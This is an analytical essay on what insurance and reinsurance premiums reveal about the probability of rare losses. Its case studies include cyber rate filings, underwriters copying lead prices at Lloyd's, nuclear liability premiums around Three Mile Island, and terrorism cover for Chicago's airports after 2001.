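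Capital probably still played some part. Premiums for other kinds of insurance grew by 19% a year in 1985 and 1986, up from about 5% in the early 1980s. This comparison is a crude version of Froot and O'Connell's test, and it suggests a cause that affected more than liability insurance. However, that cause could have been lower interest rates or the unexpected claims on old policies, since those claims affected other lines too. In *Reinsurance and the Liability Insurance Crisis*, Berger, Cummins and Tennyson (1992) documented large shocks to the supply of reinsurance in the early 1980s, followed by disruptions to its price and availability. They concluded from a statistical analysis of insurers' profits that these problems played an important role. Shrinking reinsurance may explain the shortage of cover better than the tripling of premiums, since higher expected claims alone would make cover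 expensive but not unavailable.

### When catastrophe models disagree

None of these studies isolates how much insurers charge for ambiguity. A researcher would need to know the range of estimates an insurer considered, and insurers rarely publish that. Hurricane insurance comes closest to making this possible because the rival models are fairly well known. Bradley describes a leading modelling firm that combines 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will reach land, and a Florida review of the industry that used an ensemble of 972. The models disagree partly because there is so little data to fit them to. The standard database of hurricanes on the American Atlantic coast holds about 300 storms, only a third of them major.

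When insurers average competing models, which the industry calls blending, the result depends on whether they average losses or probabilities. Suppose one model puts the 1-in-200-year loss at $1 billion and another at $3 billion. Severity blending averages the losses, so the insurer prepares for $2 billion. Frequency blending averages the probabilities. If the models put the annual chance of a loss above $2 billion at 0.1% and 0.7%, the average is 0.4%. That is below the 1-in-200 limit of 0.5%, so the insurer can prepare for less than $2 billion.

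In the working paper behind their hurricane study, Dietz and Niehörster (2019) compared premiums from frequency blending and severity blending with those from the capital rule described earlier, in which α is the weight the insurer puts on the most pessimistic model. For the homes in Dominica, an insurer that used frequency blending would have to multiply its premium by at least 1.3 to match the premium at α = 0.5. With severity blending, the figure was 1.09. Two insurers with the same models and the same dislike of ambiguity could therefore quote quite different prices if their analysts blend the models differently.

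One could run the calculation backward and infer α from market prices. The Florida premiums described earlier were about 3 times the expected loss at α = 0.5 and 3.5 times at α = 1. Dietz and Niehörster cite an estimate by Lane and Mahul that investors in catastrophe bonds and similar securities charged about 3.3 times the expected loss for US wind risk, on average over the cycle. Taken literally, that multiple implies an α of about 0.8, which would mean the investors were clearly averse to ambiguity.

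That inference depends on the assumptions about capital. If capital costs just under 12% a year instead of 10%, an insurer with α = 0.5 would charge the same 3.3 times the expected loss. If the insurer wants to survive a 1-in-500-year loss instead of a 1-in-200-year loss, the multiple at α = 1 rises to 4.5, and a multiple of 3.3 would imply an α close to zero, meaning that the insurer was drawn to ambiguity. Because α affects the price only through the amount of capital, market prices alone can't separate a dislike of ambiguity from the cost of capital. Dietz and Niehörster warn against reading much into the comparison, partly because they left out the insurer's other business.

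Oh's study of liability insurance comes closer to a field estimate of how uncertainty affects prices. Oh found that social inflation, the rise in court awards caused by changing attitudes and legal developments, accounted for nearly two thirds of the annual increase in liability prices since 2018. The study compared prices across product lines and places within the same insurer and year, which controlled for anything that affected all of an insurer's business equally. Insurers charged for uncertainty about the distribution of losses as well as for higher expected claims. Those with tighter finances raised their prices more. Profits rose, and insurers added wider safety margins to their reserves.

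In Oh's model, the extra charge comes from the combination of uncertainty and scarce capital. A dislike of vague odds alone would not obviously lead financially weaker insurers to raise prices more. Comparing strong and weak reinsurers could also help show whether scarce capital or changed beliefs raised prices after Andrew. A general loss of faith in models should affect both groups alike, while a capital shortage should make the reinsurers that lost the most cut back the most. Strong reinsurers might raise prices in either case, so the amount of cover each company sells would be more revealing than its prices.

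### Home and cyber insurance

Recent increases in American home insurance premiums show how hard it is to apply the test outside reinsurance. Keys and Mulder (2024) found that rising construction costs explained 35% of the growth in premiums after 2017. Another 20% came from an increase in the extra premium associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in disaster risk, which went from $220 in 2017 to $615 in 2024. Premiums increased most in the places most at risk, and differences in construction costs could not explain that pattern.

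Insurers might have charged more in risky places because they came to expect worse disasters. But a home on a dangerous coast also needs more reinsurance than one inland, so a rise in reinsurance prices would produce the same pattern without any change in beliefs. Keys and Mulder cite reinsurance prices as one of the influences on recent premiums. Comparing risky areas with safe ones can't separate the two causes, because both should raise premiums most in the risky areas. Separating them would require comparing two areas that face different perils but rely on the same reinsurers.

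In cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, a change in the threat seems to have come first. Woods's *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* describes a market that for two decades rewarded insurers willing to sell cover they did not understand. Customers and brokers sought the underwriter with the lowest price and the fewest requirements, so insurers that knew more about the risk could not use that knowledge. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, ended this arrangement and made room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push their customers toward better security.

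On this account, cyber insurers responded to evidence about the danger, much as liability insurers did in the 1980s. But ransomware claims also cost insurers money, so a price increase after a wave of attacks, like one after a hurricane, could come from scarce capital or changed beliefs. The clearest evidence of a capital shortage would be if the insurers that had lost the most on ransomware also charged more for unrelated cover.

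Insurers do not always overcharge for risks they cannot model. In the years before ransomware, cyber risk was highly ambiguous, and experiments suggest that underwriters would have charged extra for that ambiguity. Instead, competition favoured the insurers that charged least and asked the fewest questions. Anyone who had read the low prices of those years as a forecast would have concluded that the danger was small.

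## Underwriters observed at work: guesswork, copying and following

In the United States, some of the insurers that set low cyber prices in the years before ransomware had to explain their reasoning to a regulator. An insurer that sells in a state's regulated market must file its policy wording, its application questions and the formula behind its premiums. State laws forbid rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Anyone can read these filings, which record how insurers priced cyber risk when they had almost no loss history.

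*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it set its premiums. Many insurers admitted that they had no credible history to work from. They relied instead on outside reports, guesses, competitors' prices, their own underwriters' experience, or figures from another kind of insurance.

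One insurer told its regulator that it had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people accused of mismanaging money they hold for others. It chose that line for its "similar limit profile and expected development pattern", meaning that maximum payouts were similar and claims should take about as long to emerge and settle. Neither similarity is related to how often hackers break in. A third took the frequency of attacks from two surveys, one of them from 2011, and based the cost of some losses partly on a 2003 business journal.

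*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by the same researchers, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, reproduces one of the simpler calculations, for a small-business policy. The insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It reserved 35% of the premium as a profit load and charged $153. An outsider who has this filing knows the exact load and can work back from the premium to the 0.20% probability. But insurers that priced this way took their numbers from industry and academic reports, which the outsider could have read directly, so the premium adds no new evidence about attacks.

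Other insurers explained that they started from their rivals' prices, which Romanosky and colleagues translate in the slides as "We're using someone else's guess." One set its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors" and applying its own judgment. Another used one competitor's rates for a narrower policy and an average of several competitors' rates for a broader one as outer reference points for its own. Even an insurer that cited its underwriters' 40 years of combined experience included their knowledge of competitors' rates in that experience.

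Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that copying rivals' rates was common and appropriate. The practice makes some sense, since a rival's rate may reflect claims that a newcomer has never seen. Its frequency is uncertain, because the researchers sampled filings to capture the range of practices, not to measure how often each occurred. The insurers' explanations in those filings had to satisfy a regulator, and a rate close to one the state has already approved is easy to defend. Insurers also sell cyber cover outside the regulated market, where they do not have to file rates.

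A filed formula still leaves the underwriter considerable discretion. Of the 69 distinct rate schedules in the sample, 39 adjusted the premium for the customer's answers about security. In one Californian example, the underwriter chooses a multiplier between 0.80 and 0.90 for a customer with a written and regularly updated security policy. The schedules multiply several such factors together. If five factors each had that range, the combined multiplier could be anything from 0.33 to 0.59. Two underwriters could then agree on every fact about a customer, and one could still quote a price 80% higher than the other.

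### How reinsurers arrive at one price

A team of researchers spent three years among reinsurers in London, Bermuda, continental Europe and Asia to see what underwriters do, beyond what insurers record in filings. *Toward a Social Practice Theory of Relational Competing* (Jarzabkowski and Bednarek, 2018) draws on 382 interviews and 935 observations across 22 reinsurers and three brokers. Most of the observations were half a day spent beside an underwriter at work.

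Several reinsurers usually share each deal, and all of them receive the same price. The insurer that wants cover first asks several reinsurers for quotes, which they make without seeing each other's. It then picks one quote to set the price. It rarely picks the lowest, because too many reinsurers might then decline to take part. The reinsurer whose quote it picked becomes the lead. The insurer offers the deal at that price to the others, including some that never quoted, and each either asks for a share or declines.

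Underwriters put a good deal of effort into guessing what everyone else will quote, although the quoting stage is supposed to produce several independent opinions. They follow the trade press, swap gossip at conferences and adjust their quotes. One explained that when the firm's own figure looked too expensive, the firm lowered its quote towards its best guess at the market price. Others quoted high, hoping to raise the price for everybody. None of this requires collusion, and Jarzabkowski and Bednarek cite a European Commission report that found no evidence of it. A quote made this way is partly a view of the risk, partly a forecast of the market and partly a bargaining move.

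Some underwriters did stick to their own view. In 2009 a manager quoted high on a Japanese deal that he considered "badly underpriced", knowing that he might lose the business. His opinion had no visible effect on the market price, which was still low when the Tōhoku earthquake struck Japan two years later. Being right once doesn't prove that he had special insight.

An underwriter may take a share at the lead's price without agreeing with it. One joined a deal because the people at the lead firm were "sound blokes: really bright and really careful". Another thought a deal was poor but took a small share to support an old client.

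Many of these risks have no commercial model because the data are too thin or the causes too complex to standardise. Bednarek, Jarzabkowski and Spee (2015), in *Calculating at the Frontier*, found that underwriters who specialise in such a risk share methods for pricing it, and all express the result as a rate on line, which is the premium divided by the most the reinsurer could pay. A premium of $5 million for $100 million of cover is a rate on line of 5%. If the loss is all or nothing and the price contains no loads, the rate equals the implied probability of a loss. Two deals at 5% therefore look equally risky, even if one price comes from a detailed hurricane model and the other from a few pages of notes.

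*Making a Market for Acts of God* (Tsanakas, 2016), a review of the book that came out of the fieldwork, describes how an underwriter called Ria priced deals of the second sort: commercial property in Pakistan and motor insurance in India. Underwriters in her position rely on market rates, comparisons with other deals and what they know of the client. Tsanakas remarks that they do not deal with deep uncertainty by considering several probability distributions, though theories of ambiguity assume they do. A formula such as α-maxmin might still predict their prices, but it would not describe how they reached them.

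The fieldwork also revealed a reason for high prices after disasters that has little to do with capital or beliefs. Reinsurers expect a client that has just had a large loss to pay more for some years afterwards, which they call payback. Loyalty can also keep prices down. Many underwriters had already sent cheap quotes to Japanese insurers when the 2011 earthquake struck, and most decided not to revise them. Payback raises prices mainly for clients that have had losses, so in Froot and O'Connell's test it would look like learning about the peril. It can't explain why cover for unrelated perils became more expensive, but it may account for some of the extra rise in hurricane prices after Katrina.

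An underwriter's willingness to quote at all can depend on office habits. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Bermuda and Lloyd's really can learn from each other* reports on a study of more than 800 recorded transactions in the two markets. Bermuda underwriters formed their first impression of a deal from the model's results, and had "traditionally struggled to write information-scarce, hard-to-quantify risks". A refusal from such an office may mean only that the underwriter had no model results to look at.

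### Leaders and followers at Lloyd's

Underwriters at Lloyd's have followed one another for centuries. *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026), a report the Lloyd's Market Association commissioned from the consultancy Oxbow Partners, cites the broker James Barnes. He told a parliamentary inquiry in 1810 that when underwriters see a policy begun by someone whose judgment they trust, they "will follow his example".

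Followers today usually rely on the leader for the policy wording, the structure of the cover and the handling of claims. Those who see themselves as potential leaders tend to price the risk on their own. Those who only supply capital may check it much less closely if they trust the names at the top of the slip, the document that records the terms and each insurer's share. Everyone the consultants interviewed rejected "blind follow", and regulators expect followers to understand whether a price is adequate.

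Insurers in the association's survey said that they led on 43% of their business by premium, on average. The consultants suspect that in much of this business the insurer leads in name only, heading the slip without shaping the terms. They equally doubt followers' claims to influence the price, which some interviewees dismissed as a myth that spares followers' pride. Counting the leaders may therefore overstate how many people have formed a serious view of a risk.

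Some followers delegate the decision altogether by joining a consortium, in which they pay the leader a fee to underwrite on their behalf. The share of Lloyd's premiums written through such arrangements rose from 3% in 2017 to 7% in 2024. Reputation also seems to matter more where claims records are sparse. The Lloyd's Market Association identifies nuclear risks, which have little claims history, as a class where the reputation of named underwriters matters significantly. Most insurers judge leaders by market gossip and reputation, and only a few use structured criteria such as past results.

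### Counting opinions instead of insurers

Suppose an insurer that studies a new risk refuses it 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 40% of the time if it is safe. One refusal then doubles the odds that the risk is dangerous, so an outsider who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to about 18%. If twenty insurers studied the risk separately and all refused it, the odds would double twenty times, rising about a millionfold, and the outsider could be almost certain it was dangerous. But if only one insurer studied the risk and the other nineteen copied its decision, their refusals add no evidence, and the outsider should stay at 18%.

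With prices, following can be a matter of degree. Suppose all twenty insurers would make equally large and unrelated errors if they worked alone, and each of the nineteen followers gives the leader's price a weight of w and its own estimate a weight of 1 − w. The average of their twenty prices is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

equivalent independent estimates = 400 ÷ [(1 + 19w)² + 19(1 − w)²]

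If w, the weight followers give the leader's estimate, is 0.9, twenty prices carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Even if followers weight their own estimate and the leader's equally, the twenty prices are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

Followers can decline a deal, but the finished slip doesn't show refusals. Suppose a quick check leads a follower to sign 95% of well-priced deals and 80% of badly underpriced ones. To collect nineteen signatures, the broker would have to approach about 20 followers for a well-priced deal and 24 for a badly underpriced one. An outsider who saw only the finished slips could not tell from the signatures which deal was well priced.

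### Why underwriters copy

An underwriter may copy because someone else probably knows more. When Lloyd's was still a coffee house, retired merchants acted as lead underwriters for voyages on routes they had once traded, and underwriters who had never seen those waters followed their terms. This kind of copying spreads real information, but only what the leader knows. If underwriters copy mainly for this reason, they should choose leaders for their expertise, including small specialists, and abandon a leader whose prices turn out badly. They should also copy less as they gain claims experience of their own. Consistent with this, several cyber insurers promised regulators that they would review their prices as their own experience grew, although one regulator had demanded annual reviews.

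Fear of blame would produce a different pattern. An underwriter who loses money alongside twenty competitors has an easier time with the board than one who loses it alone. An underwriter who fears blame would therefore tend to copy the majority or the best-known competitor, even when a specialist disagrees or the firm's own analysis points the other way. The most revealing evidence would be a gap between the technical price in the firm's files and the price it quoted. Quotes should also vary more when competitors cannot see them if underwriters fear blame from peers, but not if they fear blame from their own managers, who see the quotes either way.

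Peer pressure exists in these markets. Smets, Jarzabkowski and colleagues spent a year watching underwriters at Lloyd's for *Reinsurance Trading in Lloyd's of London*, and were struck by how easily the underwriters combined competition for profit with gentlemanly conduct towards rivals. In the wider fieldwork, underwriters complained about colleagues and competitors who quoted too low. This pressure discourages low prices more than high ones, so it could keep a price above what many underwriters privately think is needed.

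Insurers may also end up alike because they use the same policy wording or the same catastrophe model. The Lloyd's Market Association, which has 59 member firms, helps draft standard policy wordings. When Romanosky and colleagues studied American cyber insurance, the first six policies they coded contained 88% of the types of covered loss that they eventually found in 67, although industry experts had told them that policies differed too much for a sample to be informative. Exclusions varied more than covered losses. Bradley notes that insurers, reinsurers and regulators all turn to specialist firms for their catastrophe projections, and finds little sign that insurers have their own procedures for handling ambiguity beyond averaging.

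If shared tools are the cause, many insurers should change their terms together soon after a new form or model version appears, while insurers that use a different one should not. A revision like AIR's cut to its hurricane estimates in the late 1990s could lower the estimates of every insurer that licenses the model, and an observer might think those insurers had each changed their minds independently. Identical exclusions, such as those in the standard forms that now exclude AI, are also weak evidence that insurers share a fear, because attaching a ready-made clause takes far less thought than writing one.

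In *The reinsurance market in the face of change*, Jarzabkowski, Bednarek and Spee worry that growing reliance on catastrophe models will erode underwriters' judgment and lead them to underestimate losses. Judgment is noisy, but its errors partly cancel out across underwriters, unlike an error in a model they all use.

### The profit in disagreeing

Copying should not keep a price too high for long, because an insurer that thinks the leader is charging too much can undercut it and take the business. On this view, a high price that lasts reflects the opinions of many insurers, not only the leader's, because every insurer with spare capital had the chance to undercut it and none did.

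Insurers do undercut one another. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) found that cyber insurance prices fell as more insurers entered the market. In the reinsurance fieldwork, one underwriter won a 20% share of a deal by quoting low, and two colleagues complained that he was "destroying the market".

In a shared deal, though, the undercutter also lowers its own price. If a deal has an expected loss of $1 million and a likely price of $5 million, a reinsurer with a 10% share would expect to make $400,000 before expenses and the cost of capital. If it won the lead and a 20% share by quoting $4 million, it would expect $600,000. But a reinsurer that would have received 20% anyway would expect $600,000 instead of $800,000. Undercutting therefore appeals most to reinsurers that would otherwise get little of the deal, and least to the large ones that others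 tend to follow. The undercutter also needs other reinsurers to accept its price, unless it can cover the whole deal.

Some underwriters refuse on principle to undercut other reinsurers. One was new to a deal that had suffered a large industrial fire the year before. He had not paid any of the claims and could have undercut the reinsurers that had. He decided this would be wrong and quoted high, even though he might end up with no share of the deal.

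Where insurers can easily undercut each other, nothing stops prices from falling below the expected loss. In the early cyber market that Woods describes, customers and brokers kept moving to the cheapest and least demanding insurers, and the filings suggest how this could reinforce itself. In the earlier auction example, the winning quote averaged $750 per home, while the true cost was $1,250. A newcomer that based its rates on those of the competitor winning the most business would start from $750 and might go lower to win customers, even though nobody had evidence that the homes had become safer.

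An insurer that thinks a price is too low can decline the business, but it cannot easily profit from being right until the losses arrive. Competition therefore corrects high prices more readily than low ones. It took about two decades for careless cyber insurers to suffer heavy losses from ransomware, and a mistake about a 1-in-200-year loss could last much longer.

Even in cyber insurance, the correction may not last. AXA XL's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* warns that construction companies handling large payments may be getting policies with minimal controls against fraudulent transfers. AXA XL sells cyber cover, so it has an interest in criticising laxer competitors, but its complaint closely resembles Woods's description of the market before ransomware.

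## Working back from premiums to the chance of a loss

The cyber filings list prices for several amounts of cover, which makes them more informative than a single quote. The price of each extra slice of cover depends on the chance that a loss will be large enough to reach it. One Californian insurer's formula charges a retailer with $50 million in revenue $4,964 a year for up to $1 million of cover. The retailer bears the first $25,000 of each loss (the deductible). A second million of cover adds $655 to the price, and a third adds $561.

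If those prices contained no loads, the insurer would expect to pay $655 a year on the second million. It would therefore put the chance of a loss reaching that slice at about 0.066%, or 1 in 1,500. The same calculation gives about 1 in 1,800 for the third million and 1 in 125 for the first $500,000. In general:

average chance that a loss reaches into a slice = price of the slice ÷ size of the slice

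This method requires no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but it only works up to the highest limit the insurer sells. Estimating the chance of a larger loss requires fitting a curve to the prices and extending it.

### Fitting a curve to 6,828 prices

Woods and colleagues did this with 26 Californian rate filings. They calculated what each insurer's formula would charge a hypothetical retailer with $50 million in revenue for liability cover, at every combination of limit and deductible on offer. This produced 6,828 prices. They set a factor to 1 wherever the formula left it to the underwriter's discretion.

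For each insurer, they then guessed a distribution of the retailer's annual losses and calculated what a policy with deductible D and limit L would pay:

- nothing, if the loss is below D
- the loss minus D, if the loss is between D and D + L
- L, if the loss is above D + L

With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $275,000 on a $300,000 loss. It pays $1 million on either a $2 million loss or a $2 billion loss. Weighting each payment by its probability gives the expected payout, which the researchers assumed equalled the price. They compared these predicted prices with the filed ones, adjusted their guess at the loss probabilities, and repeated the process until the average percentage error stopped falling. The search used a swarm of trial solutions. Each moved partly towards its own best result so far and partly towards the best result found by any of them.

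They tried six families of curves on each insurer. The gamma distribution did best for 16 of the 26, with an average error of 22% across all 26. They then averaged the best curve for each insurer into what they called the County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution, after Francis Galton's method of estimating an ox's weight by combining fairgoers' guesses.

Treating the premium as equal to the expected payout ignores loads, so the inferred probabilities are too high. Anyone who knew the load could scale them down. Woods and colleagues also acknowledge that some insurers may have underpriced cyber cover to collect claims data or to diversify away from natural catastrophes, and this underpricing is hard to correct for.

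### An expected loss sixty times the premium

The resulting distribution gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of losing between $100,000 and $10 million, which seems plausible, but an expected loss of $428,000 a year. The average base premium for this cover, usually with a $1 million limit, was $7,211, so the expected loss is about 59 times the premium it was inferred from.

Most of the difference comes from losses that no policy in the study would have paid in full. Losses of $1 billion to $10 billion account for 54% of the $428,000, although a retailer with $50 million in revenue would go bankrupt long before paying out $1 billion. One of the 26 curves accounts for 99.2% of the probability of losses above $100 million. Woods and colleagues call inferences beyond the maximum limit "essentially extrapolation" and note that including this one set of prices more than doubled the expected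 loss. They kept it to show the problems that later work would have to solve.

The outlying curve is even stranger than the $428,000 suggests. Its published probabilities for losses up to $10 billion add up to only 64%. The other 36% lies above $10 billion, and the expected-loss calculation omits it. Averaged over 26 insurers, that is a 1.4% chance of a loss above $10 billion, which Woods and colleagues mention but say they do not know how to interpret. Counting each of those losses as exactly $10 billion would raise the retailer's expected loss to about $137 million a year.

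That curve cannot describe the insurer's prices well. If the retailer had a 36% chance of losing more than $10 billion, a policy with a $1 million limit would pay out in full more than one year in three, and its fair price would be at least $356,000. The highest base premium in the study was $21,084. The software probably left out the far end of the curve when it calculated expected payouts, so a curve with an absurd tail seemed to fit. The University of Innsbruck's follow-up project, *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, included plans to test the method on artificial data with a known distribution, which is a good way to catch such mistakes.

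Fixing the software would not solve the underlying problem. A February 2015 filing by the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company contains 55 prices, with limits up to $10 million, and three different curves fit them about equally well. The last three columns of the table follow from the parameters that Woods and colleagues published. The fair price is for $1 million of cover with a $10,000 deductible.

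| Curve | Average pricing error | Fair price | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Expected loss with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 14.7% | $7,000 | 1 in 24,000 | $43,000 |
| Power law | 14.9% | $7,500 | 1 in 8,700 | Infinite |
| Gamma | 15.3% | $6,200 | Practically zero | $7,400 |

Under the power law, a loss ten times as large is only about a fifth as likely, so larger losses add more to the average, which grows without limit. Under the gamma curve, very large losses almost never happen. We can't tell from the prices which curve is right, because the insurer would pay the same $10 million for a $20 million loss as for a $20 billion one.

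Higher limits would help, but only one of the 26 insurers sold more than $50 million of cover. It priced a $1 billion limit at 56 times the price of a $1 million limit. Woods and colleagues also left out five filings for extra layers of cover on top of an existing policy. Those layers cover larger losses, but insurers mostly priced them as a percentage of the policy underneath, so they may not have formed a separate opinion about those losses. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* argues that much of the AI and cyber tail has no knowable probability. In that case, a fitted curve would produce a number for something that nobody, including the insurer, had estimated.

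### Nuclear premiums and Three Mile Island

Researchers had tried to estimate accident risks from nuclear premiums decades earlier. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island power plant. He based his estimate on what private insurers charged to cover damage outside a typical reactor's site. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) extended his calculation to every layer of the cover, using his assumption that 58% of the premium was available for claims.

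| Layer of damage | Premium per $1 million of cover | Implied annual chance of reaching the layer |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $2–5 million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| $6–10 million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $11–20 million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| $21–40 million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $41–95 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

Several of these premiums are exactly half of the one above, which looks more like a rule of thumb than separate estimates. The last row is also suspicious, because the price per million is the same for damage of $95 million as for damage of $41 million, even though the larger loss must be less likely. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools explained that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. So $1,000 was a minimum charge for capital, and insurers might have asked for it whether they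 thought the chance of a loss was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million.

Six years after the testimony, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Damage claims were settled for $25 million, which falls in the layer whose premium implied a chance of 1 in 1,061 per reactor each year. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 implied 1 in 33,000 for an accident of that size. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so the observed rate was 1 in 500. Wood concluded that the insurers had been wrong by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66.

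This accident is the best evidence that premiums for a risk with almost no record can contain a better estimate than the official one. Under the official figure, the chance of such an accident in 500 reactor-years was only 1.5%, compared with about 38% under the insurers' figure. But one accident is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, at the 95% confidence level. An insurer that routinely overcharges will also seem to have estimated better whenever the official estimate turns out to be too low. The accident tested a price in the middle of the insured range, so it provides little evidence about damage above $95 million.

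The insurers sold no cover above that amount, and Wood describes how hard it is to interpret a missing price. Taken literally, a refusal is an infinite price, which would imply that a worse accident was certain. The insurers may instead have thought that the worse an accident was, the less likely it was, but refused to cover a loss they couldn't diversify. An early accident could have ruined them before the premiums had built up a fund.

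Premiums from later years gave a less believable answer. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, started from an average premium of $800,000 and assumed that 60% of it went on administration. The insurers' price schedule implied an average loss of about $35 million in a serious accident, so:

implied probability = (0.4 × $800,000) ÷ $35 million = 0.9% a year

With about 100 American reactors, that would mean almost one serious accident a year, at least thirty times the regulator's estimate. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that the insurance was extremely expensive to administer, that insurers thought reactors far more dangerous than the regulator did, or both. Which of these was true cannot be determined from the premium alone. Operators also eventually paid less than the premium, because the insurers refunded part of it after ten years. In 1983 the insurers returned 37%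 of the premiums collected in 1973, the year of Denenberg's testimony. If they had expected to return that much, his 1 in 1,700 should have been closer to 1 in 4,800.

### What the liability cap was worth

The nuclear premiums had a second use. The Price-Anderson Act caps what American reactor operators must pay after an accident, which saves them the cost of insuring against anything worse. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to put a value on that saving. They had the premium for the first $160 million of damage and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. To fill the gap between them, they used a log-logistic curve, with damage q in millions of dollars:

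chance that damage exceeds q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^a × q^b)

Two conditions are enough to determine a and b. One paper valued the liability cap at $60 million per reactor per year when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

In *Capping Environmental Liability*, a comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contract and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million, when in fact they paid the first $160 million of any accident. Under that assumption, a $5 billion accident cost the insurers nothing, so the premium put no limit on its estimated probability. Since such an accident would actually cost them $160 million, a modest premium implied that it was unlikely.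 Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the corrected subsidy at $13.3 million before the change in the law and $2.3 million after it.

The corrected figures are also flawed. They are supposed to satisfy two conditions: an expected payout of $280,000 a year on the first $160 million, and a chance of 8 in 10 million that damage exceeds $10 billion. But the fitting procedure expressed the curve's error on each condition as a ratio and chose parameters that made the two ratios multiply to about one, so a curve that is ten times too high on the first condition and ten times too low on the second would pass. Solving the two conditions exactly gives a ≈ 2.61 and b ≈ 1.24, which puts the expected damage between $560 million and $10 billion at about $33,000 per reactor per year, roughly 1/400 of $13.3 million.

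The same procedure gave peculiar results for Canada, where operators' liability was capped at C$75 million. From a single premium of C$125,000 for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, Heyes and Liston-Heyes derived ten estimates of the subsidy, ranging from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. Almost all of this variation came from the assumed worst-case damage, which ran from C$1 billion to C$100 billion. Assuming that a C$10 billion accident was ten times as likely raised the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million.

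Heyes later rejected both American estimates. Writing in the policy magazine Regulation (2002), he admitted that he and his co-author did not think their number was more accurate than Dubin and Rothwell's. The method assumes that someone inside the insurance company knows the real odds and that an economist can recover them from the price. Heyes thought nobody at the company knew them, and called this "symmetric ignorance". By then both sets of figures had appeared in testimony to Congress, and an expert witness had quoted the $22 million figure in a Canadian court.

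His objection applies most strongly to rare, very large losses. An insurer can know something about $25 million accidents without knowing anything about $10 billion ones. For the $10 billion accidents, the method uses a probability supplied by the regulator, so even a perfect calculation would partly repeat the official estimate that the premium was meant to check.

### Chicago's airports in 2001

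Economists often use Chicago's O'Hare airport to show how far a price can move after a catastrophe. The original figures come from Walter Knorr, Chicago's chief financial officer, who testified to a US Senate committee six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He said the city had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of war and terrorism liability cover, and its insurer now wanted $6.95 million for $150 million (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2004), in *Challenges for Terrorism Risk Insurance in the United States*, round the second premium to $6.9 million and attribute the policy to O'Hare alone, but the policy also covered Midway, the city's other airport.

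If every claim used up the whole limit and the prices contained no loads, the implied probabilities would be:

- before: $125,000 ÷ $750 million = 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000
- after: $6.95 million ÷ $150 million = 4.6%, or 1 in 22

The second figure is 278 times the first. Insurers may have learned a great deal from a single attack, since few of them had considered its method or scale. But they had also lost much of their capital. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan put the insured losses at $32.5 billion, most of which fell on reinsurers that had already suffered from natural disasters and falling share prices. Most of these reinsurers sharply reduced their terrorism cover or stopped selling it.

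The cost of holding capital could account for the entire new price. An insurer that set aside the full $150 million, at the 10% annual cost used in earlier examples, would need $15 million a year before allowing anything for claims. Even if an attack had no chance of happening, a capital cost of 4.6% on that sum would explain the $6.95 million premium. Insurers rarely set aside the full limit for one policy, but after September 2001 they had reason to fear several large claims at once and had less reinsurance to fall back on.

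The 1 in 6,000 is no better as an estimate. In *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) describe how American insurers included terrorism in ordinary property policies at almost no extra charge, even after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing caused $725 million of insured damage. They attribute this to insurers treating a danger's probability as zero when it seems to fall below some threshold. Chicago's policy named terrorism and had its own price, so its insurer had presumably given the risk some thought. Still, if most of the market was ignoring the risk, competition would have kept that price low. The 278-fold rise may therefore reflect insurers going from neglecting the risk to being alarmed by it, without estimating it carefully at either point.

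Prices for other customers suggest that insurers were charging by rough category. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the few insurers selling separate terrorism policies charged 5% to 10% of the limit, depending on location and type of building. Chicago's 4.6% was just below that range. According to the San Diego Tribune (2002), an insurer offered the Golden Gate Bridge $90 million of terrorism cover for $550,000, or about 0.6% of the limit (1 in 164). To get it, the bridge also had to buy $10 million of property insurance from the same company for $1.2 million, or 12% of the limit, and its managers turned the offer down. Some of the charge for terrorism may have been in that second premium, so the low price doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer thought the bridge much safer than the airports.

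### What survives when the load is unknown

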